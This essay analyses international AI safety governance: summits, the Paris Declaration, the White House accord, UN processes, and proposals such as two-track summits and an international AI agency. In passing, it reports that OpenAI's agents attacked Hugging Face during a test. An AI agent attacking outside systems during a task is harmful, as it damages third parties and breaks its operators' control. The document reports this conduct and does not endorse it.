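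*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He pointed to the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecoms, to illustrate what an AI institution might do. He also wanted every country to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. Singapore has not published a draft, so the proposal could still become a narrow safety treaty or a very broad one.

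### Washington and Paris

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A separate internal team and then an outside auditor should check those controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

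The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei, who signed it, called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

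Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But if each company chooses its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. Boeing employees had a similar conflict of interest when they checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November has a wider scope, naming cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). It builds on the company commitments made at Seoul and does not mention the New Delhi summit. President Macron hosted both the November meeting and the February 2025 summit, which barely mentioned frontier risk, so a change of host cannot explain the change of subject.

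Its signatories made three sets of promises:

- They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and publish findings that are not sensitive.
- Developers will disclose known risks and have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments and companies will share information on serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

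The addition of internal use is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not from a product on sale. Other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to continue as before. The declaration has no deadlines or budget. It relies on the existing network of government testers to make results comparable, and commits the signatories only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

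The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups on the first day. The Dutch government's list a day later adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. The wording also differs, as the Dutch version includes verification in its sentence on urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not.

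Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on both the White House accord and the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories. Their signatures gave the Paris coalition a link to the most advanced models, which it could not get from Washington. That link is fragile because the White House had asked both companies in September to keep new models from British testers, and it could make a similar request again.

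In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in signatories' markets. This would put more pressure on companies, much as foreign governments do with airlines that have weak regulators. European customers are valuable enough for this to work, but no government has yet made it a rule, and the Trump administration would probably treat it as a trade barrier.

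### Safety and computing power at Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados called their November meeting the Special Summit on AI Safety. Its organizers planned no negotiated text. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the United States was sending a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were expected. The organizers excluded military uses from the programme and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages.

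At the close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice. Guterres wanted the framework within a year but leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to finish it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

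The summit's other requests went well beyond controlling dangerous models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI. The Bridgetown Call to Action also urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres separately proposed a global fund for capacity-building. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted AI to spread faster in poorer countries.

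Some of this is safety work. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its tax system. Models can also be less safe in languages that their developers rarely test, so local testers may find faults that the developers would miss. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, which would require staff who could recognize the emergency.

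A pool of processors is less clearly connected to safety. Researchers could use it to test models, but a ministry might prefer to use it to train a farming assistant or attract start-ups. Those may be good uses of public money, but only testing serves the summit's stated subject. If the proposed fund does not reserve a share for testing and incident response, the model of competing tasks predicts that visible projects will take most of the money.

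Bridgetown therefore began with the combination of safety and promotion that the AI summits acquired over several years. Promotion did not displace an established safety duty, so this was not mission drift, but setting up a new forum did not keep promotion out. The Paris Declaration also opens with the wish that AI be "useful, and widely available to all" and describes its aim as laying the foundations for safe adoption.

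### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

One of the UN's two permanent processes on AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel can describe evidence relevant to policy but cannot tell governments what to do.

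The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. Its remit includes safe AI, but also human rights, open-source software, differences between national rules and the gap between rich and poor countries. It ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce both a common way of testing frontier models and a framework for access to computing power, so the pairing at Bridgetown had already been proposed.

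The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and 170 countries took part, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026). Guterres said that 111 of them had never joined a discussion on AI before. A group limited to the governments of frontier developers could not include so many countries, and countries that never host a developer can still suffer from an attack.

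Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also found a serious weakness in that the scientists and diplomats worked separately and had no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before the next Dialogue in May 2027. With its account of the OpenAI agents, published just as world leaders were arriving in New York, the panel has at least shown that a body with a broad remit can deal with a narrow danger in detail.

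### The cost of many forums

A government can block one forum more easily than several. If the Finnish and Norwegian governments had waited for American agreement, they might still have no text. France could use its month chairing the Council regardless of Switzerland's plans for Geneva, and a government that disliked the Paris text could still attend the meeting in Barbados.

But the forums repeat one another's requests without settling the details. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked the Security Council for better reporting of AI incidents. The same request appears in the September call and the Paris Declaration, and Guterres said in Bridgetown that he wanted near misses included. None of the published texts specifies who should receive the reports, what they must contain or how soon companies must send them. If each forum writes its own definition of an incident, a company could have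 to fill in several sets of forms for the same event, or find that an unusual case fits none of them.

The number of forums also favours large governments and companies. The Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit and Britain's G20 meetings all fall in 2027, the year Guterres wants the risk framework finished. The United States can send specialists to all of them, while a small country may have one diplomat covering AI, telecommunications and cybercrime. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part, which would help with travel but not with the shortage of people who understand the subject.

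Companies can choose the promises that suit them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted auditors at home but were not on the Dutch government's list of companies that promised in Paris to share incident information with other governments. Microsoft was on that list but did not accept auditors at home. A regulator that later accuses one of these companies of breaking a promise will first have to establish which promises it made.

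Governments could reduce these drawbacks without merging the forums. The network of testing institutes could write one definition of a serious AI incident for the September, Paris and Bridgetown groups to adopt. They would still need to choose and fund an office to collect incident reports. The OPCW has had such an office since 1997, whereas members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing about whether to create one.

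## Proposed designs for AI and the case for a broad agenda

An office that collects reports of AI incidents will need them from countries with no frontier developer, because a model can do damage anywhere. Many of those countries want something in return, such as computing power or trained staff. Supporters of a broad agenda therefore argue that it serves safety. They say that these countries will accept duties only if they gain something, that their participation gives the rules legitimacy and reach, and that the harms they already suffer from AI deserve attention too. If all of this is right, a summit that offers development as well as safety will do more to reduce catastrophic risk than one that offers safety alone.

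### Buying restraint with technology

The main precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which states accepted inspections in exchange for technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 that a treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other governments, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to join unless the treaty also guaranteed them peaceful nuclear technology. The paper cites research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of this technology persuaded some states to join.

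They also built a mathematical model of a similar bargain for AI. Two states, a leader and a laggard, both want to be first to reach transformative AI. In each round, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any discovery only it has.

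Suppose that each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and that the leader has five and the laggard three. Each state earns 0.45 from each of the three discoveries they both have, and the leader earns 1.8 more from its other two. That gives the leader 3.15 and the laggard 1.35. If the leader makes a sixth discovery and hands over an older one, it earns 3.6 and the laggard earns 1.8. If the leader makes the sixth discovery and hands over nothing, it earns 4.05.

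The leader may still choose to share, because the laggard stops its own research in return. The leader then cannot lose the race, and only one state is causing accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, the race begins again.

*The IAEA Solution* concludes that when the prize for winning is large, this deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, both sides cooperated when the laggard was two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind preferred to race, and a leader three or more ahead preferred to stop sharing. Cash payments can fail where sharing works, because a laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will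 refuse the deal.

The model therefore supports an exchange between close rivals, such as the United States and China, much better than it supports a general fund for poorer countries. Most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration cannot threaten to win the race. In the model, a leader may share with a distant laggard whose research would cause damaging accidents, but few of these countries do such research. They can offer other things, such as incident reports, access for investigators, controls on chips that pass through their ports, and a refusal to host developers that want to escape regulation elsewhere. Aid improves safety only if it is conditional on contributions like these.

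The form of the aid also matters. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides the options into resources for developing AI, access to advanced models, and money. A supplier can cut off access to a model if the recipient breaks its promises. But according to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, many calls for sharing appeal to technological self-determination. A government that wants this will not be satisfied with a service that foreigners can switch off. It may prefer its own computing power, which could also help it build the systems that other governments fear.

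The evidence on nuclear aid is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite a study by Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that states receiving help with civilian nuclear energy were more likely to pursue weapons, but that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. AI aid could also go mainly to allies. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences which countries benefit from AI.

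Critics can also doubt that these countries need a reward, since several of them signed the warnings at Bletchley Park and Seoul without one. But endorsing a warning requires almost nothing of a government. It is more likely to ask for something in return if it must admit inspectors or turn away an investor with weak safety practices.

### Legitimacy, reach and present harms

Rules written by a few rich countries may look like those of a private club, and other governments may feel free to ignore them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield warns of a "compute haven", a state whose weak safety rules attract developers much as a tax haven's low taxes attract companies. A coalition that left out every possible haven would have trouble enforcing its standards.

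But a larger group may agree only because it agrees on less, and more signatures do not extend the reach of a text that imposes no duties. Suppose each government has a 3% chance of rejecting a proposed duty, and the host keeps only what everyone accepts. The duty has about a 43% chance of surviving among 28 governments (0.97²⁸), but only about a 6% chance among 90 (0.97⁹⁰). These numbers are invented, and real governments influence one another, but they help explain how the New Delhi declaration could win so many endorsements while requiring so little.

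A large membership doesn't always let one reluctant government block a safety standard. Nearly every country belongs to ICAO, but its two-thirds voting rule prevents this. Defenders of wide membership would have a stronger case if they also proposed such a rule.

The case for addressing present harms is partly moral. Someone who has lost a job to AI, or whom police using AI have misidentified, has a claim on governments' attention now. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, complain that societal impact and solidarity were never central to the summits. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley Park, but its organizers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions that technology executives attended.

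Some of the sharpest criticism came from India itself. Alanoca and Okolo cite the researcher Amber Sinha, who drew on a digital rights group's mapping of the programme. Sinha found that the organizers' talk of democratization included little about sharing power and value more widely or holding companies to account.

Supporters of a narrow summit reply that other forums already cover these subjects. *The AI Summit Series*, which Velasco wrote before the Paris summit, lists the G7, the G20 and UNESCO's ethics forum, among others, and argues that none of the major ones focused mainly on advanced AI. The strength of this reply depends on how effective those forums are. A campaigner who has spoken at UNESCO for years with little result may reasonably want to speak at a summit that chief executives attend.

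Alanoca and Okolo describe the New Delhi meeting as a further move away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions. Neither the people worried about surveillance nor those worried about loss of control got what they wanted, and both lost time to investment promotion. The case for a broad agenda is therefore quite strong when it means adding a neglected harm, or a benefit that a government receives for accepting a safety duty, but much weaker when it means adding investment promotion.

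### One summit with two tracks

Shortly before the Paris summit, Lucia Velasco, Robert Trager and 28 co-authors proposed a way to keep membership broad while protecting a place for frontier risk. The co-authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and two Google DeepMind employees. Their paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, would divide each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI and include a limited group of governments and the leading AI companies, though the companies might only be observers. Track 2 would cover AI's opportunities and its wider effects on society, and many more countries could join.

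A committee of Track 1 governments would set that track's agenda and maintain a multi-year plan, while the host would set the agenda for Track 2. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, supported by a small staff that stayed on from one summit to the next. Between the annual summits, officials and experts from the core group would meet to review the science and check progress on earlier promises.

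| Part of the design | Problem it addresses | Evidence from comparable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1, with limited membership | Large groups struggle to agree on firm duties | Nuclear suppliers agreed on export rules quickly, but later exempted India |
| Track 2, with open membership | Countries outside the core group feel shut out | IAEA technical help has probably won support for inspections |
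| Three hosts planning together | Each host starts again | Frontier risk survived in Seoul, which Britain co-chaired, but not in Paris, which India co-chaired |
| Small continuing staff | Nobody keeps track of promises | The staff of the Biological Weapons Convention cannot end its members' deadlock |
| Interim meetings | Work lapses between summits | Smallpox inspections have due dates, so outsiders can see when one is late |

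Joint planning helps a new host continue its predecessors' work, whether or not that work concerned safety, so the evidence on it is less encouraging than it may seem. Britain carried frontier risk into the second summit because it cared about the subject. France and India also worked together on successive summits, but they passed on a broader agenda.

Choosing Track 1's members would also cause arguments. The possible criteria include a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its expertise and its regulations. The proposal's suggested list has 15 countries and the EU. It includes China and India but no country in Africa or Latin America. Only Track 1 members could bid to host, so no country in those two regions could host unless the list changed, even though hosting is meant to rotate between regions. Switzerland, the host in 2027, is also missing from the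 list.

This division resembles one in the first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, between states that could keep a dangerous technology and states that could not. Many governments disliked that division, and they won a promise of technology before they accepted the treaty. Countries in Track 2 would get a discussion of AI's benefits, which is worth much less. They would have a better reason to accept the arrangement if they could also send evidence to Track 1 and see its conclusions.

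The committee of Track 1 governments would not have complete control either, because each host would keep final authority over its summit's declaration and other "deliverables". A host could let the committee discuss severe risks for two days and then leave the committee's conclusions out of the final text. Concentrating political declarations on Track 1, as the paper recommends, would make such an omission more awkward but would not prevent it.

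They left hosts this freedom because presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit they can shape, and their involvement helps negotiators get commitments from others. The proposal also concedes that governments' continuing commitment matters more than any particular design. It is therefore a way to help governments that still care about frontier risk keep working on it when the host changes.

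### A single subject or a separate agency

Velasco's earlier, simpler proposal was for the whole summit series to focus mainly on advanced AI, give companies and civil society a real role, and align its agenda with the work of the national AI safety institutes. A three-to-five-year plan and working groups that continued between summits would help each host build on the previous host's work.

Her case rests mostly on the limits of people's time. Ministers and chief executives cannot attend every AI meeting, so they will skip one that duplicates the others. Those who attend cannot follow five subjects properly. A poorer host would also find it harder to organize a wide programme well, and promises on many subjects would pile up until nobody could keep track of them. The model of competing tasks leads to the same conclusion for an agency's staff.

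A single subject is harder to displace than one of two tracks, because no other subject competes for time. But a government with other interests has little reason to host a summit on that subject alone. India was willing to spend heavily on a summit about AI's impact, and might have declined to hold one about loss of control. The two-track design is meant to keep such hosts, though the tracks will compete somewhat for attention.

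Belfield proposes separate institutions that would not depend on a summit host. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and promote research and access to AI's benefits. It would grow in stages out of the safety institutes' joint work and could eventually send inspectors into the largest data centres. A second agreement would allow large exports of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards.

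This design copies the part of the nuclear system that has best protected inspection, a separate treaty backed by suppliers' control of exports. Controls on chip exports could provide similar pressure. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that Belfield counts has between six and 59 manufacturers. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a state could not stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

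Belfield answers three common objections:

- Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence they lack.
- AI is software, which inspectors cannot count like uranium. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide.
- The IAEA has failed. Belfield argues that most assessments credit it with real success in setting safeguards and detecting violations.

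Belfield's answer about data centres has held up least well. He assumed that progress would continue to depend heavily on computing power, and accepted that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the whole plan. Much of the regulation he describes applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used far less than that to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. Both rivalled some of the best American models of the time. Inspectors who watched only the largest training runs would have missed them, so inspectors would need to test what models can do as well as count chips.

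China's membership is a further difficulty. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China, partly because those allies already restricted chip exports to China. Such an agency could move faster, but it could not inspect many of the developers closest to the frontier. The exchange that Stafford and Trager describe would require China to be a member.

### Independence on paper and in practice

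The founders of an international AI agency would probably write guarantees of independence into its charter. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, the political scientist Ranjit Lall tested whether such guarantees work by comparing 53 international organizations. He relied on five donor governments' ratings of how well each organization achieved its aims, used money and responded to the people affected by its work.

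Lall scored each organization's independence twice, once from its formal rules and once mostly from a survey of the organizations' heads and their accounts. Both scores covered whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda, whether a majority can outvote a single state, and whether the organization can raise money from sources other than governments.

The correlation between the two scores was only 0.35 and was not statistically significant. Practical independence was associated with better performance in five of six analyses, and formal independence in none. In the analysis that combined all five governments' ratings, each extra point of practical independence, on a scale of six, was associated with performance about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

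An organization's formal structure may say little about how well it performs. Two UN agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, each have nearly universal membership, about 4,000 staff and a mandate to improve food security. In the British and Australian ratings of 50 organizations, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization ranked fifth from the bottom.

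Lall argues that governments create an organization for a shared purpose and later try to use it for their own ends. He disagrees with Barnett and Finnemore, who paid more attention to how staff pursue their own agenda. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) argues that staff gain independence mainly through their daily work. They form alliances with charities, companies and other organizations that share their aims and will defend the staff against governments. They also take on tasks that governments find hard to monitor.

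An AI agency could use both methods. Testing models is technical work that few foreign ministries could second-guess, and universities could supply experts and complain publicly if a government interfered. AI companies would be riskier allies because the agency would have to judge their models.

Lall's findings do not prove that independence causes good performance, since governments may give more freedom to organizations that already do well. Most of the 53 organizations work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid, where donors can see results more easily than anyone can tell that inspectors prevented a catastrophe. The ratings also cover whole organizations, so one could score well while neglecting a safety duty. But the weak link between the two scores is a good reason not to rely on a charter alone.

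### A host with other priorities

Suppose a government wants to host the 2030 summit and devote it to jobs and investment. The year before, ministers promised to agree in 2030 on a threshold for when a model gives too much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Under the present arrangement, the host chooses the themes and drafts the declaration, and no permanent official reminds it of the promise. A few governments ask for a paragraph on biological weapons, and the host, which hopes to announce a new data centre at the summit, offers them a sentence on trusted AI. They could refuse to sign, but most have investment deals of their own to announce, so they sign. The testing institutes may keep measuring the danger, but ministers never decide how much of it is acceptable.

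Under the two-track design, Track 1 governments choose the host two years ahead, so they can ask each candidate what it would do about the threshold. The chosen host reserves jobs and investment for Track 2. The continuing staff put the unfinished promise before the Track 1 committee, which adds it to the agenda. Experts work on a draft at the interim meeting, so ministers have a proposal to accept or reject when they arrive.

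The host can still leave the result out of the declaration. Track 1 governments could get around this by agreeing beforehand that they may publish their conclusions without the host's approval. But this would not help if the committee itself lost interest. If the United States wanted the threshold off the agenda, and the other members cared more about keeping the United States involved than about the threshold, they could drop it from the plan before the host had to act.
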